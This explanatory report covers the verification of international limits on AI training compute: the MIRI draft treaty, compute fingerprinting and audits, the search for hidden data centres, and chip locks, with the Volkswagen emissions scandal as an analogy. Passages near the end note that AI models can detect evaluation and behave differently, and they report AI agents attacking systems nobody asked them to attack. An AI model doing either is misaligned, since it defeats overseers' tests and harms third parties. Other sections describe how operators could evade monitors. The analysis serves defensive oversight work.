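Better instruments might not solve this. Daley's central claim is that in AI, progress on one verification problem can worsen another. Analysis good enough to detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from reports that look harmless. For example, even simple confirmations that a laboratory stayed under the limit could, over time, reveal the timing of its experiments. The other side can also store the data until it has stronger AI systems to analyse them. Fearing this, the inspected state shares less, which leaves the monitoring state with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement within the monitoring state use that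 doubt to demand stricter checks, which frighten the inspected state further.

The argument about domestic opponents comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on the geology and on how much else the cheat would have to hide. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the penalty for getting caught. Daley expects similar quarrels over how large an undeclared AI run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

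Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give inspectors only the answer to the agreed question, in a form that lets the inspected state check exactly what they collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage of other information in six small verification tasks, but he admits that nobody has shown filterability working against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists set a precedent by spending two decades working out methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, though Daley thinks there will not be that much time with AI.

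The feedback loop is a forecast based on analogies, and its effects could be less severe than Daley fears. If filtering improves faster than the analysis of leaked data, better technology would leave more room for agreement. The loop also applies only where both sides already want some restraint. Daley assumes they do, but acknowledges that a country that expects its lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join an agreement.

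Catching a violation in time could be as hard as finding a hidden one. The IAEA's deadlines can work because turning reactor material into a bomb takes at least days and often months. Daley points out that a monitor who discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model has given no warning, so he wants checks during the run.

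## A ban on training AI above a set amount of computing

No AI treaty with inspectors exists yet, but researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, contains the full text and a commentary on each article. The researchers believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and that developers are not on track to make it safe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs. A Coalition Technical Body would do for AI chips roughly what the IAEA does for uranium.

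The ban limits computing as a second choice to limiting what an AI system can do, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector with the right access can, however, count the operations used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step on a chip.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
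| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved techniques only, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

The main limit is low enough that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so overseers don't have to argue about motives.

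An inspector can count operations only on chips whose location is known. The MIRI draft therefore requires each country to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and bring it into a declared facility. Within 120 days the country must submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, and then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

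The draft bases its registration threshold of 16 H100s on how long a cluster that size would take to reach the training limits. Together, these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and on the draft's optimistic assumptions they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate, the owner of an unregistered cluster could enter the monitored range, which starts at 10²² FLOP, in a week, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

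At registered sites, the technical body could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared jobs. If these do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs a consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. To make up for this, the draft relies on both countries continuing to spy on each other's AI programmes, and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a state's hardware if credible evidence shows that it is breaking the ban.

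### Thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, though not as a ban. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

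Ansari's review of the engineering behind such rules, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that they relied on companies' own figures. Neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check a reported total or detect an unreported training run. That may be tolerable where exceeding the threshold only brings extra duties, since a developer gains little by understating the total. Under a ban, the same false figure could give a country a lead in AI, so verification has to be much better.

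The level of the cap also affects how hard the ban is to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international rules. Four named a level above which training would be banned outright, with one choosing 10²⁴ FLOP, one 10²⁵ and two 10²⁷. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. A high cap is much easier to verify because only enormous sites can break it quickly, but it also permits much more powerful models. MIRI chose a lower cap, which is safer but makes violations harder to find.

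### Declared jobs and undeclared ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared activity and ruling out undeclared activity, much as nuclear inspectors learned to do after Iraq. The overseer checks declared activity by confirming that the operator produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. It rules out undeclared activity by accounting for all the computing at known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

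Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could cover both halves of the task.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of their activity | Depends on chips and suppliers that rivals may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips for comparison with declared jobs | Needs new equipment and analysis |
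| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing from signs such as power use | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Others cannot easily check the findings |

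The layers are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to get past several at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them.

The report by Baker and colleagues covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the rate used in the MIRI draft, three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the EU's threshold and more than 20 times MIRI's limit. Enforcing the MIRI ban would therefore require detecting smaller training runs than those the report covers.

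### One request, from tap to audit

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, follows one job through the proposed system of fingerprints and random audits. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches a group of servers through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable fingerprints the traffic in batches, without separating this request from the rest.

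A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre sends the same fingerprints to the operator and the verifier. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the data to check that the tap has sent nothing else. It then stores the data and writes a manifest listing which fingerprints belong to which jobs. The operator can no longer change its account, and the verifier has learned nothing about the contract.

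Weeks later the verifier chooses some fingerprints at random, including the one for the batch with the contract. The operator sends the stored data, the model and a record of the settings it used to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. The facility has at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each set checks the data against the fingerprint and runs the model again on the same request. If the declared model wrote the summary, the rerun should reproduce it. The computers also check whether the job was training or ordinary use and whether the model was on an approved list. They release a verdict only if they all agree, and both sides receive the same message.

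The design needs several sets of computers because Cankaya doubts that two rival states could trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss the change. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's system requires both sides to trust only parts such as glass splitters, which contain no logic and which either side can examine in a laboratory.

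Much of this would work for an outmatched overseer, because a verifier can see that two fingerprints differ without being able to build the model. The operator must also keep its records, so the verifier can recheck old jobs with better software and may catch a disguise that worked at the time. But Cankaya acknowledges that some questions still require judgement, such as whether a new model belongs on the approved list. He suggests using AI inspectors for those, but nobody yet knows how well they would resist deliberate deception.

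The system is also easier to fit to chatbots than to training, which MIRI wants to cap. Requests and answers are small, and a self-contained group of a few hundred chips can handle them. A training run may spread across a whole data centre, with huge volumes of data passing between the chips. Monitoring a run like that requires either one perimeter around the entire cluster or much faster taps inside it.

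### A fault or a breach

If the operator cannot produce the data behind a fingerprint, it has failed the audit. If the rerun gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the model or a machine may have failed. If the trusted computers' results don't match, no verdict leaves the facility and both sides have to investigate. The operator also has reason to suspect the verifier, which could rig its equipment to fail and use the pattern of failures to leak secrets.

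Even working equipment can produce mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends partly on how many requests the chips handle at once, and a slight difference can occasionally change a word in the answer. If a verifier ignored small differences, a cheat could hide information in them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that, with one existing method of checking, each token (a word or part of a word) could conceal about a tenth of a bit of data. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

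Exact reruns would close most of that gap. If the operator records every setting that affects rounding, the verifier can demand a perfect match. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes this possible for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

Hardware would still break down. Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model suggest about one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day at a site with 200,000 chips. If such failures occur independently, the daily number would typically vary by about 10 either way. A verifier who investigated every day with more than 112 failures would raise a false alarm about one day in twenty, and an operator who staged ten extra failures a day would usually escape notice on any given day. Over a month, the verifier could detect the extra failures, because chance variation would then hide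 only about three a day. Each staged failure could carry only a few bits of hidden data, so staging failures is a poor way to steal a model. But the same calculation applies to any mismatch that could have an innocent explanation. A longer record makes it easier to tell a fault from a breach, but the verifier must wait longer for the answer.

Under the MIRI draft ban, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. A site with 10,000 H100s can complete a forbidden training run in 28 hours, so the run could finish before the country has to respond. Cankaya would have both sides settle mismatches by a procedure agreed in advance, but he doesn't specify the steps.

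### What existed by 2026

Nobody had built the whole system by 2026. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would fingerprint everything entering and leaving a data centre, but so far they have only simulated part of it in software. The design draws on earlier proposals, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that suggested treating a data centre as a sealed perimeter with monitored exits. Evidence for other tools comes from Ansari, who rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms, and from the experiments Cankaya collected.

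| Tool | Results so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting device | Simulation running at 39 megabits a second | A working device |
| Software that identifies training from power and network data | 95% accuracy across ten types of model | Systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
| Cryptographic proof that a declared model gave an answer | 803 seconds on one AI chip for a model with 13 billion parameters | Lower cost for large models |
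| Tamper-resistant operation counters in AI chips | Ordinary counters in existing chips, meant for debugging | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread widely |

In Cankaya and colleagues' most demanding case, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times what the simulation handled. They expect specialised hardware to manage this rate. Other engineers have built devices that remove hidden signals from network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record trading data. Cost does not look like the main obstacle. The hard drives to store a year of the data centre's output would cost about €22.5 million, a deliberately high estimate that is still less than 1% of the cost of the site. A small team might build a demonstration device in a few months.

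Errors are a bigger concern. The software that identifies training was 95% accurate at sites where nobody was trying to fool it, and even at that rate it would misclassify 50,000 of every million jobs.

Cryptographic proofs could replace the isolated facility, because the verifier would not need equipment near the operator's data. For a fleet of 200,000 chips, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips working only on proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If every check passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But the fleet would answer about 17 billion requests a day, so nearly 5 million of them could still break the rules. If each took an average amount of computing, they would occupy about 56 chips, which would take about seven months to perform 10²⁴ operations. That much undetected computing is a modest threat to a cap on training,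 but it could be a serious threat to a ban on using AI to design weapons.

Smaller experiments were under way. Amodo Design, an engineering company, had run early tests of wiping a machine's memory so that nothing could remain hidden in it. It was also studying whether glass splitters work on the very fast links between AI chips. Two researchers, Hausenloy and Li, had turned Anthropic's Claude into an inspector that uses power and temperature readings to distinguish training from ordinary use.

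### Finding a data centre nobody declared

This equipment monitors only sites that overseers already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit falls. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to break the MIRI ban if it used its chips as efficiently as the draft assumes.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
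|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with a huge power supply | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

Satellites are good at finding larger data centres. One program for recognising them in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit of satellite detection at around 10,000 H100s, though they note that this rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips.

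Those results assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state tries to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Overseers might therefore well miss a site that could reach MIRI's limit.

Overseers could also trace where the chips went. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for many of the rest but still leave about a million with no known owner, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Even when overseers know who owns a chip, they may still not know which building it is in. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15% of the chips.

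New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If overseers record every chip from the factory onwards, the hidden stock cannot grow much, and it ages, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. A country that hid chips before joining would have its biggest advantage at the start, when the inspectors had the least experience.

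### Chips that enforce the limit themselves

Some engineers hope to put the limit inside the chip to avoid most of the inspection. In one design that Ansari reviews, each chip has an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip would enforce this, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to supervise everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

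Such a limit has an advantage over inspection because a chip that needs a fresh licence stops working unless the licence is renewed. Under an ordinary treaty, a country can keep cheating if nobody notices the breach or nobody is willing to respond. North Korea kept its reactor after expelling its inspectors, but a country that expelled chip inspectors could run its data centres only until their licences expired. The MIRI draft mentions a version in which several countries must approve each renewal, so that the others could shut down the chips of a member that withdrew.

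Somebody would still have to count the chips, because the millions already in use have no such lock. Adding locks to new chips would not restrict old ones held in an undeclared building. Inspectors would have to find the old chips and then retrofit, monitor or destroy them.

A lock that counts only one chip's operations also cannot detect a breach of the ban, because the ban applies to a training run, which adds up the work of many chips. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 working continuously performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year. It would pass MIRI's monitoring level in four months while handling ordinary customers' queries, but it would need 32 years to reach the level of the ban. The licensing authority would therefore need to know which chips were working together and on what.

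A state that owns the chips can also take them apart in private and look for a way around the lock. Ansari thinks fully tamper-proof chips are unrealistic against such an opponent and recommends designs that show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. That evidence helps only if an inspector checks for it. The lock may also have a weakness from the start, because the companies that design and manufacture the chips could leave a way in for their own government. Overseers would therefore have to inspect factories as well as data centres, and no inspection could completely rule out the hidden sabotage that worries Cankaya.

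Whoever issues the licences would also gain the power to switch off a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any such action. That requirement would be another structural limit, and somebody would have to check that no party can act alone.

Built-in limits could still greatly reduce the work of monitoring. Inspectors might check seals and serial numbers at a site a few times a year instead of monitoring every job, as they would have to today. Simpler physical limits may help sooner. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than answering requests did. An operator could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which an inspector could check without understanding the model.

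### When the same computing buys more

A fixed cap can lose its value even if everybody obeys it. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year's models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are more capable than the last. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time any agreement took effect, models trained at the limit could be much more capable than those of 2025.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years it has fallen by a factor of 81, so a training run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP achieves what once took 10²⁴. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unregistered could complete the smaller run in nine days, while the larger one would take them two years. The danger that the cap was meant to prevent would then have arrived even if every country had kept to the cap and the overseers' measurements were all correct.

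The technical body could lower the thresholds. Its director could do so immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from both the United States and China. A lower threshold would make smaller hidden sites matter, and those are the hardest to find.

The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research. It would ban or control work on more efficient training, better AI chips, and methods of training across scattered sites. Compliance with these restrictions is much harder to check than a register of chips. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing auditors inside organisations with a high risk of doing forbidden research. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor. But it also estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge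 of AI, and it acknowledges that a few of them with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Deciding whether a paper on medical imaging also contains a general advance in training requires the kind of expert judgement that the compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

Existing models raise the same difficulty. The draft lets people keep using them, and it does not count improvements that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. Its authors say that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an old one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably too weak for this to matter much. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. An inspector who found only registered chips, an approved model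 and no training in progress would still need to find out what the model was working on.

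## Volkswagen's emissions: a limit that held only during the test

No one has yet tried to cheat the compute cap in the MIRI draft, but Volkswagen cheated the American limit on car exhaust at a time when regulators had good instruments and years of practice. In September 2015 the company admitted that its diesel cars contained software that cleaned the exhaust properly during the official test and much less on the road. The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide. The cars had passed in government laboratories, and a university team with a grant of less than $70,000 found the excess emissions.

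### The cap and its test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen's cars had to meet an American standard of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforced it.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the test. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn without the car moving. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds for 31 minutes, averaging 34 km/h and never exceeding 91 km/h, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Shorter schedules cover hard acceleration and air conditioning. Because the schedules are fixed, any laboratory can repeat a result, and the standard for passing is clear.

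Besides requiring cars to pass the test, the law banned defeat devices, which are features that weaken the emission controls in conditions drivers normally meet, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Manufacturers had to list and justify every feature that changed how the controls worked. A laboratory could measure a car's emissions, but regulators relied largely on the manufacturer's own description of its software to enforce the ban. A car that regulators had registered, inspected and approved could therefore still contain a feature that the manufacturer had not declared.

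The United States tested cars more thoroughly than Europe did. ICCT (2015), a comparison by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, found that American regulators repeated the manufacturers' tests for about 15% of vehicles. Manufacturers also ran about 2,000 tests on cars that customers had already driven for 16,000 or 80,000 km. In Europe nobody repeated the approval tests, and only some countries checked cars in use. But the American tests of used cars used the same kind of rollers and the same driving schedules as the approval tests, so the same cheating software worked on all of them.

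### A car with two modes

Volkswagen cheated because its methods of cleaning the exhaust had drawbacks. Some of its cars had a trap that stored NOx and needed regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to break down the NOx, which used up the solution. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, reduced the urea dose on the road so that their larger cars could have a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and more time between services.

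In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to a statement of facts as part of its guilty plea to the Department of Justice. According to that statement, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel car that both met the new American emissions standard and attracted enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed an idea from Audi and wrote software that recognised the speed schedules used in the official emissions test. The emission controls worked fully only when the driving matched a schedule. The rest of the time they worked much less, and NOx sometimes reached 35 times the standard. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

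Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. A supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, and that meeting the emissions limit there put more strain on the exhaust system than it could take for long. They then made the software better at recognising the laboratory. Cars would now start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. The software would also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers. The company put this feature into new cars from 2013 and later into older ones during maintenance. Employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

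### Three cars and a portable laboratory

The ICCT exposed this while trying to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible. European Commission researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the European limits on the road, so the ICCT wanted to test European makers' cars in the United States, where the limits were stricter.

The International Council on Clean Transportation hired a team at West Virginia University. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) records that the team proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387. The team planned to test in West Virginia and Florida but went to southern California to find suitable cars. There it was able to use CARB's laboratory, which gave it official results to compare with its own.

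The team rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5, and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. They fitted each car with portable gas analysers that sampled the exhaust as it drove. To check that the analysers were accurate, they ran the Passat in CARB's laboratory with both the portable instruments and the laboratory's own. In the spring of 2013 they drove the cars along five routes. The table shows the average NOx on each route divided by the standard, so 1 is exactly at the limit.

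| Where | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARB's laboratory, official test | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego streets | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the standard but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

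Ordinary causes explain some of the variation. For example, NOx rises while a diesel car burns soot out of its particle filter, and the Jetta did this on one of its two motorway runs. But on the other run it still emitted nearly ten times the standard. The road runs also began with warm engines, which should have made the standard easier to meet than in the official test, which starts cold.

The BMW was a useful comparison because it used the same kind of urea system as the Passat. Its results suggest that a manufacturer could meet the standard, or come close, in most driving. But its emissions were nearly ten times the standard in the hills, and no regulator had accused BMW of cheating when the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) reviewed the case. A high reading on a steep road may only mean that the emissions controls work less well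 there.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone either. They warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars and suggested technical reasons for the Passat's results, such as a catalyst that was too small or a urea dose set low to postpone refills. They had recorded the breach but did not recognise it, and they took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens were "operating as intended".

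### Seventeen months of explanations

The team presented its data at a workshop on 30 March 2014. Volkswagen employees had already learned of the results and soon set up a task force to deal with regulators' questions. In April the task force told a supervisor how much the company could be fined for each car if regulators found the software. According to the Department of Justice, supervisors then chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

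CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests of its own. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to fix what it described as a software problem, but none of these explanations accounted for the readings.

CARB did worse when it accepted the company's word. In January 2015 it refused to approve Audi's 3.0-litre diesel cars for the next model year until Audi confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

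Volkswagen had more difficulty explaining the emissions of cars with the smaller 2.0-litre engines because CARB had measurements. Regulators threatened to withhold the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. Supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with CARB on 19 August. One employee ignored the script and told CARB that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted to the defeat device, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. The case covered about 499,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines in the United States. Cars with larger engines later brought the American total to about 585,000.

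Testing revealed the excess emissions within a few months, but it took seventeen more months to find out who was responsible and why. This required a reading that Volkswagen could not explain, control over something the company wanted, and an employee willing to disobey instructions.

Volkswagen agreed to a $14.7 billion settlement in June 2016. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* also lists a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties from January 2017. But the prospect of large fines did not make the company confess in April 2014, when it already knew that outsiders had measured its cars' excess emissions.

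### Passing the test and obeying the limit

European officials had partly stopped asking whether cars obeyed the limit. European law required cars to meet it "in normal use" and banned defeat devices. But the Greens/EFA's *Hearing of Mr Alexander Dobrindt* (2016) recounts that approval authorities and testing companies told a parliamentary inquiry their job was only to apply the official test. This left nobody at that stage responsible for whether cars met the limit in normal use.

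Volkswagen knew what the emissions test involved and prepared its cars to pass it. An AI-wielding body could do the same with a tripwire it knows about. Some AI models can also tell when they are being evaluated, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave in use.

The same case is encouraging for overseers who are outmatched by the body they monitor. The West Virginia team could not have explained Volkswagen's engine software, but they did not need to, because the amount of NOx leaving the exhaust pipe does not depend on what the manufacturer wrote in its application. A few engineers found what years of official testing had missed by measuring the gas in conditions the software did not identify as a test.

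The team had advantages that other overseers may lack. It measured what the law limited, could rent the cars without asking Volkswagen, and had a laboratory result to compare with each Volkswagen's road result. An inspector outside a data centre has only indirect signs of computing, such as power use, and the operator or its government can refuse entry. The Volkswagen case therefore favours limits on quantities that outsiders can measure without the body's help, and a compute cap only partly fits that description.

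Independent measurement also led to little action in Europe for several years. Before the West Virginia team started work, researchers there had shown that diesel cars greatly exceeded the limits on the road. A European Parliament inquiry later concluded that the European Commission had lacked the political will to act on high NOx emissions.

### Testing on the road

American regulators changed their methods within a week of the public accusation. On 25 September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks, and CARB announced enhanced tests for diesel cars. On 2 November CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen that the new tests had found evidence of a defeat device in the 3.0-litre cars, which it had approved in March on Audi's assurance. Volkswagen denied the charge that day, but Audi conceded on 19 November that the cars contained a defeat device.

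Less than six weeks of different testing had uncovered a device that had escaped detection since the 2009 models. This is strong evidence for changing the test without giving the manufacturer time to adapt. It is weaker evidence about future cheats, because Audi's engineers had written their software for the old tests and regulators now knew what kind of trick to look for. Carder and colleagues suggested going further, with "surprise" driving schedules or schedules that regulators replace from time to time.

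Europe was already preparing road tests when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) had analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using European data that came mostly from members of the working group drafting the new rules. The parliamentary inquiry found that the Commission should have steered this group towards portable equipment sooner, and that member states had committed maladministration by failing to take an active part.

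Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport and air quality office, told the inquiry that road tests alone would be far from enough. He said regulators also had to test cars in use and have the authority to act on the results (Fortune, 2016). The Commission had proposed some of this in January 2016. In *Bienkowska replies to EMIS Questions*, the industry commissioner described a plan for more independent testing and more checks on cars already on the road.

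## A cap on the share of computing spent on more capable AI

In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers and executives proposed limiting the share of computing that an AI company spends on making its models more capable. They wanted to slow AI progress without stopping it, an aim they called pacing. Outsiders cannot measure that share for themselves the way they could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust by renting the car.

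In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing AI development. AI models had begun to help build their successors, and he thought this had made progress much faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm that they had. He also wanted common limits for companies in democratic countries and coordination with China.

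Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean or how to carry it out. On 30 November, Amodei gave part of an answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a principle for pacing the frontier.

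### The speed limit and the pacing principle

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a future model might build its own successor, which would build the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and proposes a waiting period as one way to set a limit before that point.

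Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal in full. A company with a frontier model that has "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

Under the pacing principle, the government would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei also considered limiting how much computing companies use for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he was open to both but more enthusiastic about the thresholds, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested a federal body,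 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was needed.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It also postponed starting to train its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

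### Objections to Amodei's plan

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to the September essay. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thinks Amodei is sincere, but he argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise the proposals when they get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because governments require them, and that industry captures monitors who lack that backing. The November essay partly meets this objection by asking Congress for a law, but Anthropic can withdraw its own promise to wait 14 days.

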